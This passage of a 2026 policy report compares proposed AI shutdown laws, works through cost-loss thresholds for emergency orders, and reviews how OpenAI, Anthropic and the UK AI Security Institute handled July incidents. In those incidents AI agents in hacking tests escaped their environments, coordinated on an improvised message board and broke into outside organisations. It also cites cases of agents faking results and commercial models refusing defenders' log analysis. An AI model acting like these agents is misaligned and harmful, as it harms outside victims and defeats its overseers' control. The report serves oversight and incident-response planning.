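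The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary order an emergency response before an incident occurs, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The power would extend to a developer's own use of a model, so the secretary could act on a model that a company was still testing.

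However, the harm would have to result from the model evading its developer's or user's control, helping someone develop a weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A faulty update that made dispatch software rank heart attacks below noise complaints might kill more than 50 people across the country without meeting any of these conditions. The Kill Switch Act handles this case better because it covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

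The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules cover more events than its shutdown power does. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm, and reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. It objects that the government would learn a lot but could act only on very large events. That is mostly right, although early reports would still help the secretary anticipate a large event. A shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would also require some developers to report to the commerce secretary.

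Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch on every advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked that request, though the Senate can still take up the bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

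California's proposal is so far a set of recommendations that four experts prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom, who released them on 18 November. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they could do so if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would also need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

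| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing: ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or loss of control, sabotage or concealment without any harm | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The company's judgement | A dangerous model that its company refuses to contain |
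| Decision-maker | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | The company | State officials |
| Deadlines | Report within 15 days; obey an order "as soon as practicable" | Report within 72 hours; each order sets its own timeline | None in Kennedy's description | Report within 48 hours, down from 15 days; shut down immediately |
| Penalty | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | Up to $10 million a day for each violation of an order; up to ten years in prison if wilful | None in Kennedy's description | Left to legislation |
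| Money | None | Fees that pay for registering developers | None in Kennedy's description | A surcharge on audit fees, for a public computing service |
| Duty to rehearse | None, though companies must keep the ability to shut down | None attached to the emergency power | None in Kennedy's description | Developers must demonstrate that they can shut down |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee | In two House committees | Blocked from fast passage | Awaiting a bill |

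None of the proposals would fund a response, so a hospital or dispatch centre that needed extra staff because of a shutdown order would have to find the money itself. California comes closest to requiring a rehearsal, but a developer could demonstrate a shutdown on an idle test server, which would reveal little about what happens when millions of customers lose a service at once.

The two House bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that section, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could challenge a shutdown order by arguing that it came from the wrong department. The Department of Homeland Security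 (DHS) would reply that it was acting on an incident that had already occurred. Congress could prevent this dispute by adding a one-sentence cross-reference, which would be much better than having lawyers settle it during an emergency.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the states. Its sponsors aimed it at closely related state laws, including California's, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, it would block new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list clearly covers California's 48-hour reporting rule but does not obviously cover a state shutdown order. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast found a week later that no bill text had followed.

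Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which any unpassed bill has to start again. He has some influence, since his party will control the House in January and has elected him to its leadership. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). California may move sooner, since its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

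### How likely must the harm be?

All four proposals leave out how sure an official should be before acting. The senior officials in RAND's European exercises asked for agreed thresholds, and the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting is a simple way to calculate one. If protecting a crop from frost costs $100 and a frost would otherwise cause a $1,000 loss, the farmer should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 10%.

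Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *p* the probability of that loss if nobody acts. Acting costs *C* whatever happens, while waiting costs *p* × *L* on average, so acting is cheaper on average when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

Suppose shutting down a widely used model for a few days would cost its customers and developer $200 million and prevent a possible cyberattack that would do $5 billion of damage. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of the attack is above $200 million ÷ $5 billion, or 4%. An official who puts the chance at 5% should therefore order it, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. Few officials would be comfortable doing that, which is a good reason to agree on the threshold beforehand.

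The threshold depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose. If the developer expects to bear only $500 million of the $5 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own threshold is 40%. This is the main weakness of Kennedy's bill, since even a sensible company would order a shutdown far too late for everyone else. An official may instead act on very weak evidence, because the shutdown costs her department almost nothing and she would take much of the blame for a disaster.

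Officials with uncertain evidence should wait only if they expect to learn something worth the delay. Suppose they think the chance of the attack is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average is 5.5%, which is above the threshold, so they should shut the model down if they have to decide now. But if an expert could tell them which figure was right, they would shut it down only in the 10% case, and their expected cost would fall from $200 million to $125 million. Waiting for the answer is worthwhile if it adds less than $75 million of expected damage, or 1.5 percentage points to the chance of the attack. During a fast-moving cyberattack, the added risk might reach that limit in an hour.

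False alarms matter because real emergencies are rare. If officials receive 1,000 reports of a model out of control and ten are real, each report has a 1% chance of being real, so they should not shut anything down on a report alone. Suppose they then use a quick technical check that catches nine of the ten real cases but also flags 10% of the 990 false ones. It flags 108 reports, and each has an 8.3% chance of being real.

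| Response to each flagged report | False reports flagged | Chance it is real | Threshold | Total cost | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 10% | 8.3% | 4% | $21.6 billion | $45 billion |
| Shut down | 30% | 2.9% | 4% | $61.2 billion | $45 billion |
| Shut down, but only half the loss is avoidable | 10% | 8.3% | 8% | $21.6 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Shut down, at $500 million each time | 10% | 8.3% | 10% | $54 billion | $45 billion |
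| Slow the model down, for $20 million, and avoid half the loss | 30% | 2.9% | 0.8% | $6.1 billion | $22.5 billion |

In the first row, shutting down is the right policy even though 11 of every 12 shutdowns are false alarms. But the policy might not survive politically, because after the fifth false alarm companies would be slow to comply and legislators would want to repeal the power. The simple form of the rule doesn't account for either reaction. In the second row, where the check is worse, the same policy does more harm than good. Spending money on a better check could therefore be worth far more than a larger penalty for companies that disobey.

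The last row gives the best argument for responding in steps. Slowing a model down, or disabling one of its abilities, is so much less disruptive than a shutdown that it makes sense even on poor evidence, and it gives experts time to learn more. The Kill Switch Act directs CISA to consider such a scale when writing its rules, from throttling a model to moving customers to an older version. The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary restrict only some uses or users, a power that would have been useful in June.

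Under this rule, a $200 million shutdown would not be worth ordering to prevent another $100 million of damage, the lower limit in the Kill Switch Act, even if the damage were certain. American agencies commonly value a prevented death at somewhat over $10 million, so the bill's alternative limit of ten deaths is roughly consistent with its financial one. For damage of $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's figure, the same shutdown would be justified at a probability of 20%, so the secretary would need fairly good evidence but nothing close to proof. The bill's words "foreseeable and material" could mean 2% or 50%, and two secretaries could apply them very differently.

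With so little data on AI failures, any estimate of *p* is much less reliable than a frost forecast. An attacker or commercial rival might also fake signs of a rogue model so that the government shuts down a useful one.

### Whether to grant the power in advance

The case for advance authority is that it makes an emergency response faster and more precise. Officials without a clear power either spend the first hours asking lawyers what they may do or use a blunt measure, as the Commerce Department did. They could also ask the company to stop, and most companies would probably agree if the danger were obvious. But a company might hesitate if it would lose customers to a competitor, or if its contracts made it liable for an outage. A legal order may also protect a willing company from customers' lawsuits.

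Misuse is a serious risk because a government could use the power to switch off a model to punish its developer. It could threaten a company that refused military work, or take a rival's product off the market before a big launch. The FRONTIER Act has stronger protections than the Kill Switch Act. The secretary has to state the reasons for a final order in writing, notify Congress of any order within three days, and set out what would end it. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement, lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date. A company can ask DHS to reconsider, but the request counts as denied if the department does not reply within five days.

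Even the FRONTIER Act limits review of provisional orders. A company can request a hearing, but the secretary who issued the order also chooses the hearing officer. Until the order becomes final, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. If the secretary let the order lapse before then, a judge might never consider whether the evidence was sound, even though six weeks offline could ruin a small developer. Congress could require a judge to approve a provisional order within a few days of its being issued, which would still let the government act immediately.

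A second risk is to the people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that have built services on it. In the invented county, the dispatch vendor's software might run on a model that DHS has switched off. The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify customers "to the extent practicable", so the county's notice could be an email sent overnight. The county would cope because it has kept its old ranking software and ten call-takers.

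Backups of this kind also make it easier for officials to order a shutdown. A shutdown may cost $200 million if hospitals and utilities can manage without a model for a week, but it may cost $500 million or more if they cannot, and officials would then need much stronger evidence before ordering one. A government that wants a credible shutdown power should therefore help essential services pay for backups, which none of the proposals does.

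Shutdown powers are weakest against models that have already spread. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but that the most capable systems run across many computers. A shutdown order works reasonably well when one company hosts every copy, but does little about a stolen model or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Although the FRONTIER Act extends orders to modified versions, a developer cannot delete copies from other people's computers. For such models, officials would have to rely on the fourth power and direct utilities, banks and cloud providers to protect themselves. The American bills, however, concentrate on the developer.

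On balance, the arguments favour a narrow power granted in advance, with graduated steps, short time limits and quick court review. The government would still need people who could use it well. The Kill Switch Act would require CISA to write technical rules for the world's most advanced AI companies within 90 days of enactment. In an emergency, the agency would also have to judge whether a model was out of control and verify that it was off. The bill provides no money to replace the staff CISA has lost. The FRONTIER Act creates an under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department, but its registration fees would not pay for an emergency team.

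Rehearsals would make the decision easier as well as faster. If a developer warned its customers and then switched a model off for ten minutes at a quiet hour, they would learn which services failed and how long their fallbacks took to start. Officials would also get a first estimate of the losses a shutdown would cause, which they would now have to guess during an emergency.

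## How response arrangements held up in the real incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had to stop its own tests of how well AI agents could hack. The tests ran with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and agents targeted real organisations on the internet while trying to complete their exercises. Each tester could end its tests without a new law, a budget vote or a court order, so stopping them should have been easier than it would be for a government to shut down a company's model.

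| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act against outsiders | Main intrusion, 11–13 July | One incident in January, three from April onwards | 25–28 July |
| Staff notice | Warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July; full investigation from 19 July | 24 July; the January incident in August | 28 July |
| Tests stop | From 19 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| Victims and authorities hear | Hugging Face on 20 July; no mention of a government | Victims from 27 July; no mention of a government | National Cyber Security Centre on 28 July |
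| Public hears | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using the internet without permission and exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

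The security team opened an incident on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared internal service. The team took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed exposed passwords and reported a flaw to the developer. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

The 5 July response was quick and competent by ordinary security standards, but the team repaired the service without establishing why agents were attacking it. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it six weeks earlier. Under FEMA's cycle, a team identifies a root cause and validates a fix before closing a task, and either step might have delayed the restart.

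According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. All three alerts came at a weekend, as did most of the intrusion into Hugging Face, which is a good reason to hold drills outside office hours.

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. The two companies did not realise that they were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

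Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI had reported that all work with the family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Although the company owned every copy and badly wanted them off, shutting them down took ten days from the alert. Developers would probably have the same difficulty complying with a law that requires an immediate shutdown, unless they keep a current list of where their models run.

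Almost everything known about this response comes from OpenAI. The company invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that ended six days before the final alert. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs as out of scope. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI.

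### What Hugging Face found it lacked

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, contained it, hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement, all by 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, which unexpectedly refused. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

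A tabletop exercise would probably have missed the refusal. Someone would have said that the team would use AI to read the logs, and the facilitator would have moved on. Staff would have had to submit realistic attack data to discover the problem, as they might in a functional exercise. Hugging Face now advises other companies to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready.

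Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem by corporate security chiefs, makes the same point on the website of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell harmless leftover test code from malicious software. The post-mortem also recommends that companies give each AI agent a named human owner and authorise someone in advance to shut it down.

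OpenAI (2026) helped with the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets vetted defenders use its models for security work, although that access would have been more useful a week earlier. OpenAI does not mention paying towards the rebuilding in its published accounts of the incident, but the companies may have settled this privately. Hugging Face could afford to respond before anyone knew who was responsible. A small hospital might not be able to without a fund like the one for oil spills.

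### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on Thursday 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, as soon as it saw that its models might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents.

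Anthropic was right to stop on suspicion. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had decided to carry on, but they had no example to learn from, while Anthropic had just read about the consequences of that decision.

Notification was slower. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations, and Irregular, the company whose test environment it had used, on Monday 27 July. It could not reach one of the victims before publishing its account. The other two had not noticed anything, even though the earliest incident dated from April. For three months, then, a victim could not have started even a good response plan.

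In August, while collecting records for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had blamed operational mistakes more than the models' behaviour and accepted the models' statements that they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. The company deserves credit for the correction, but it shows that an account given after a week of investigation can be unreliable, even from a company trying to be open.

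METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. Such a review could also examine who decided to stop the tests and why it took three days to contact the victims, though its stated subject is the incidents themselves.

### One hour at the AI Security Institute

AISI had the quickest response. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, declared an incident, and contained it within about an hour of discovery. AISI ended the tests, quarantined the systems involved and, later that day, cut off all users' access to the models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, that day.

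AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

However, the agents had been active since 25 July, so the hour of fast response came after up to three days in which staff noticed nothing. The agents started four days after OpenAI's public warning. AISI had deliberately given them internet access without telling them what they must not do online, and it had as much reason as Anthropic to check its own arrangements that week.

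Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents went astray, but did not publish them until 30 July. It is unclear whether it privately warned other testers in the meantime. An agreed channel for such warnings would cost very little, and a tester could use it before fully understanding an incident.

### Plans, authority and government help

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but does not say in its reports whether anyone invoked it. The company is now setting triggers for escalation, naming the teams that must respond, and clarifying who may stop a run, notify victims and approve a restart. These improvements show that, under the six tests, it had a document but no suitable trigger or settled authority for this kind of incident. It was also still building tools to halt evaluations across the whole company.

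Anthropic's July disclosure doesn't mention a prepared plan. Somebody there evidently had the authority to stop every cyber evaluation within a day, which mattered most, but a successor could not learn from the disclosure who that was. AISI's quick declaration suggests that it had a procedure staff knew how to start.

The companies' accounts contain no sign that CISA's playbook helped. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Anthropic's disclosure mentions the playbook or any report to a government. Hugging Face mentions law enforcement but not CISA. Companies can share information with CISA confidentially, so they may have told it something. But the playbook's definition of an incident suits attacks on AI systems better than attacks by them, and its voluntary rules gave OpenAI no deadline. AISI may have found it easier to call the National Cyber Security Centre because it is part of the British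 government.

### CISA's credential leak

Ordinary cyber incidents can catch organisations just as unprepared. In May 2026 CISA had to respond to a leak of its own credentials. It publishes response guidance for the rest of the country but had no suitable playbook for this, so it wrote one during the incident.

CISA could write the missing steps quickly because leaked credentials are among the most familiar problems in cybersecurity and it employs people who know how to deal with them. An organisation facing a rogue AI agent for the first time would find improvising much harder. The leak also weakens the excuse that AI is too new for anyone to have planned properly, because CISA had years to prepare for leaked credentials and still had steps missing.

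CISA had earlier investigated a breach at another federal agency and found that the agency had a response plan but had never exercised it. Neither case proves that a rehearsal would have prevented damage, but even a short tabletop would probably have revealed that CISA's playbook did not exist, because someone would only have had to ask for it.

### The 30-minute rule and other changes

OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts researchers and security engineers when an agent does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Making a pause the default is OpenAI's most useful change, and it reverses the approach of 27 June, when staff looked for a reason to stop. Clarke and Dercon recommend the same reversal for floods.

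The cost-loss rule supports this. If pausing an evaluation for a day costs $50,000 and an intrusion costs everyone involved $10 million, a responder should pause whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 0.5%. If false alarms caused a pause every day, however, the pauses would cost about $18 million a year and would have to prevent nearly two intrusions a year to be worthwhile. Frequent false alarms would also make tired staff more likely to dismiss real alerts as false.

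Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if staff do not respond to an alert. This would help if an engineer is asleep, but not if the engineer wrongly dismisses the alert.

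OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI had improved the monitor using its knowledge of this incident. Better detection alone would not have been enough, since a person saw the 27 June alert, investigated it and let the run continue.

OpenAI also made changes that took more resources. It paused some training, moved staff to safety and security, and promised much more computing power for monitoring. By late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company has not published a budget for these changes. It plans continuous automated attacks on its own defences, but has not announced a drill in which responders would have to meet the 30-minute limit.

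Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks and introduced software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test. It asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules on isolation, monitoring and the limits of each exercise. It says external tests have resumed with these practices in place.

Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but as part of a programme that began in April, before it knew of the incidents. The programme strengthened many of the company's own systems but largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where these incidents happened.

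### Did real incidents achieve more than exercises?

The table compares how soon exercises and incidents led to visible action. For the incidents, it counts time from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July rather than from the intrusion, because the changes followed the disclosure more closely.

| What happened | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's first AI tabletop | A voluntary playbook | 7 months |
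| The Army's cyber-defence tabletop | Promised pilots, with no public results | 30 to 90 days planned |
| Exercise Cygnus | 8 of 22 lessons completed | 3 years and 8 months |
| OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations | 2 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure | OpenAI published its 30-minute rule and confirmed that its largest training run was on hold | 36 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure | Six companies signed the White House Accord, partly because of such incidents | 70 days |

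The incidents produced faster action and costlier commitments than the exercises did, and they helped prompt bills in Congress. Part of the difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic could change their own systems on their own authority, while Cygnus required work from several departments and governments. The AI companies' private exercises would make a fairer comparison, but their results are not public.

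The companies also concentrated on preventing a repeat. They added isolation, monitoring and rules for stopping a test, all of which would have helped in July. They did not announce a reserve for victims, a retainer for outside forensic teams, or backups for customers who might lose a model in a shutdown. RAND's players had asked for much broader preparations, including backups for food and health care. A real incident seems to lead an organisation to fix what just failed. Exercises can identify needs that no recent failure has exposed, but those needs rarely get funded.

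Three incidents are too few to support much more than that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The three from July are among the best known because the organisations chose or felt obliged to describe them in detail. Cases in which someone stopped a test early and nothing happened are much less likely to become public.

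The response times don't show whether rehearsals helped either. AISI counted its hour from discovery, while OpenAI counted its five and a half hours from an automated alert. AISI also had 122 test runs to handle, while METR says OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. And AISI's staff had been reading about OpenAI's incident for a week. Any of these differences could matter more than practice. To isolate the effect of a drill, an organisation would need to time similar responses before and after it, and preferably compare them with those of a team that hadn't done the drill.

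Even a real incident does not guarantee action. OpenAI's 5 July incident involved the same evaluation and gave the company a chance to investigate before anyone at Hugging Face was affected. It led to a technical repair and a restart two days later. The larger commitments came only after the agents had harmed another company and the public had found out. By 24 July, other AI executives were also publicly demanding a fuller account, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Exercises usually have no victim and often no published findings, so their organisers have to find another way to press participants to act.

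## How to track whether findings become funded and tested plans

One way to press participants is to list the fixes they agreed to make and publish how many they have completed. American auditors have followed up on disaster exercises for more than 15 years. Their work avoids much of the hindsight problem with Hurricane Pam and Cygnus because it covers dozens of exercises that few people remember.

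### Audits of many exercises

The broadest audit is GAO's *Biodefense* (2021). GAO identified 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which two or more federal agencies rehearsed a biological emergency, such as an anthrax attack or an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. It analysed 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from the real outbreaks of swine flu, Ebola and Zika. The reports contained 507 findings, of which 225 (44%) involved work by at least two agencies.

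That share is probably higher than usual, because GAO favoured exercises with many agencies. But shared findings are also the easiest to neglect. Officials from all four departments in the audit said the government had no mechanism to ensure that agencies carried out corrective actions. Each agency's head is responsible for that agency's tasks, so nobody is clearly responsible for a task that two agencies share.

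Officials in one Homeland Security office said each exercise tends to take up a problem the last one found, and that preparedness had steadily improved. This may be true of particular problems, but GAO found the same broad weaknesses in coordination and information-sharing throughout the ten years, and again during COVID-19.

An organisation can also complete every corrective action and still be unprepared for something it never rehearsed. Only 28 of the exercises had after-action reports that named the capabilities tested, and none of those reports listed supply chain security, which became one of the main problems of 2020.

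FEMA tells other organisations to track corrective actions to completion, but has struggled to do so itself. *FEMA's Progress in Implementing the Remedial Action Management Program* (DHS OIG, 2011), an audit by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department, describes a tracking programme that began in 2003. In 2007 a senior official stopped its monthly status reports, and regional staff concluded that the programme was not a priority. The server that held its database failed in May 2010. Six months later FEMA had recovered the data but not the software needed to read it. At its peak the database had about 70 users, while FEMA had more than 7,000 employees and about 9,000 disaster reservists.

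A second audit, DHS OIG's *FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), covered the large national exercises that FEMA runs every two years. It found that FEMA had not given clear guidance on how to track corrective actions or which to complete first. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012), a press release about the audit, puts the completion rate at under 40%. A party's press release is a weak source for a number, although these Democrats were criticising an agency in their own party's administration. The rate is close to Britain's after Cygnus, where officials had completed 8 of 22 lessons.

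GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) reports that FEMA had adopted a Defense Department database on GAO's advice, found it hard to use and dropped it, and was tracking lessons in Excel files instead. FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the major disasters since January 2017. Another 43% were pending, and FEMA had deferred another 27% or did not know their status. Each region had one or two people for this work, and new disasters kept taking them away from it. Regional staff who reported a problem to headquarters generally could not see what happened to it.

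FEMA launched its current Issue Resolution System in June 2022. It is at least the fourth database in 19 years, with a period of spreadsheets in between. An organisation starting to track AI findings would probably do better with one plain spreadsheet that somebody maintains for ten years.

### What health researchers have measured

Public health agencies have held exercises for decades, but researchers have studied how people experience them more than what happens afterwards. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review from 2025, started with 353 search results and 86 studies from a 2017 scoping review by Skryabina and colleagues. Its researchers read 118 papers in full and kept 15. They selected studies for their relevance to public health agencies, so the excluded papers were not necessarily poor. One of the 15 drew lessons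 from 31 tabletops that RAND researchers ran with American health departments, using participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports. This feedback is useful for designing better tabletops, but participants who give it on the day of the exercise cannot know what their agency will fund the following year.

Participants are often satisfied with exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes tabletops in four countries. In the two that reported this measure, the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared afterwards. They may well have been, since they had met the people they would need to call. But *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, where participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps.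 If an exercise misses the important gaps, an organisation could complete every corrective action and gain little.

Some of the countries in that study said joint exercises had improved their response to swine flu in 2009. This is encouraging but self-reported, and countries that join regional exercises may already be better organised than their neighbours. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and still had little systematic data for comparing programmes. None of this research gives a reliable figure for the share of exercise findings that become funded and tested plans.

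### What "closed" can mean

GAO's biodefence audit made the same four recommendations to each of four departments, 16 in all. One of the four was to monitor exercise results routinely, look for root causes and identify the agencies responsible for fixing them. GAO has since closed all 16, none of them as implemented. They depended on a committee and a working team that ceased to exist under the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy. Nobody inherited the two groups' responsibilities, and the White House took over the lead, so GAO marked the recommendations "no longer valid". The share of recommendations closed therefore doesn't show how many were implemented.

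GAO closed all four recommendations from its 2020 review as implemented, but the underlying problems may remain. GAO had asked FEMA for a way to track corrective actions, and it accepted the Issue Resolution System, which it said should work "if fully utilized". This was fair, because FEMA had built what GAO asked for. GAO had also asked FEMA to work out what resources the country needed to close its known gaps in emergency management. It closed that recommendation after FEMA had done this for six of 24 gaps and OMB had approved the result in May 2024. FEMA's work on the other 18 was due in 2025 and 2026.

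Inspectors general can call a recommendation "resolved" before the agency has carried it out. In DHS OIG's 2011 audit, a recommendation counted as resolved because FEMA was taking steps towards it, but stayed open until FEMA finished the new guidance. According to DHS OIG's *DHS Open Unresolved Recommendations More Than Six Months Old* (2020), OMB set a six-month limit for resolving a recommendation. A department can meet that limit with only a plan for corrective action. In the invented county with the compromised dispatch service, the finding would be resolved as soon as officials agreed on the improvement-plan entry, even if no one had signed the delegation or put money in the reserve.

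### Who judges closure, and what failure costs

| System | Who decides that a finding is closed | What happens if nobody fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported improvement plan | The organisation that has to do the work | Usually nothing |
| GAO's public recommendation database | GAO | The recommendation stays open in public, and Congress can ask why |
| US transport safety board | The board, which grades each reply | A public grade of "unacceptable", but no power to compel |
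| Costed national health-security plan | Mainly the government that wrote it | Donors and finance ministries may notice; no penalty |
| Nuclear-plant emergency exercises | Federal evaluators | A correction deadline, with the plant's permission to operate at stake |

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot force airlines or regulators to follow its recommendations, but it publishes a grade for each response. It rates responses to open recommendations as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and it can close a recommendation as "unacceptable action" when it gives up on getting the recipient to act. A similar grade would be useful in an AI tracker, because people could remove abandoned findings from the active list without counting them as successes.

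Health-security plans are more specific about costs. Under a World Health Organization scheme, a country can invite outside experts to score its ability to handle outbreaks, then write a national plan that estimates the cost of each improvement. But a government can publish a fully costed plan and then approve a budget for very little of it.

The nuclear system has the strongest consequences for leaving problems unfixed. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators made emergency planning a condition of running a reactor. Every two years, the plant's staff and the surrounding state and local governments have to rehearse their response to a release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates the plant, and FEMA evaluates the governments. If FEMA finds a failure serious enough to put the public's protection in doubt, the government responsible has to fix it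 and demonstrate the fix within 120 days. Lesser failures can generally wait for the next exercise. If the commission concludes that preparedness is inadequate and nobody fixes the problem within four months, it has to decide whether to shut down the reactor or take other action.

This gives the plant's owner a reason to care about the county's sirens and evacuation buses, and often to help pay for them. It also gives local governments a great deal of influence. Suffolk County, on Long Island, refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham nuclear plant because it thought an evacuation would fail. The owner finished the plant, but it never entered commercial operation.

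AI vendors in the United States have no equivalent licence to lose. A public buyer could create a similar but weaker incentive by renewing a contract only after a successful retest. The county's dispatch vendor, for example, could lose the next year's fees unless it shows within 120 days that the service can be disconnected safely. This would work less well if the county had no other vendor to turn to.

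### A usable register

A register of findings needs eight fields. Most improvement plans already have the first three, and the other five cover the steps where findings tend to stall.
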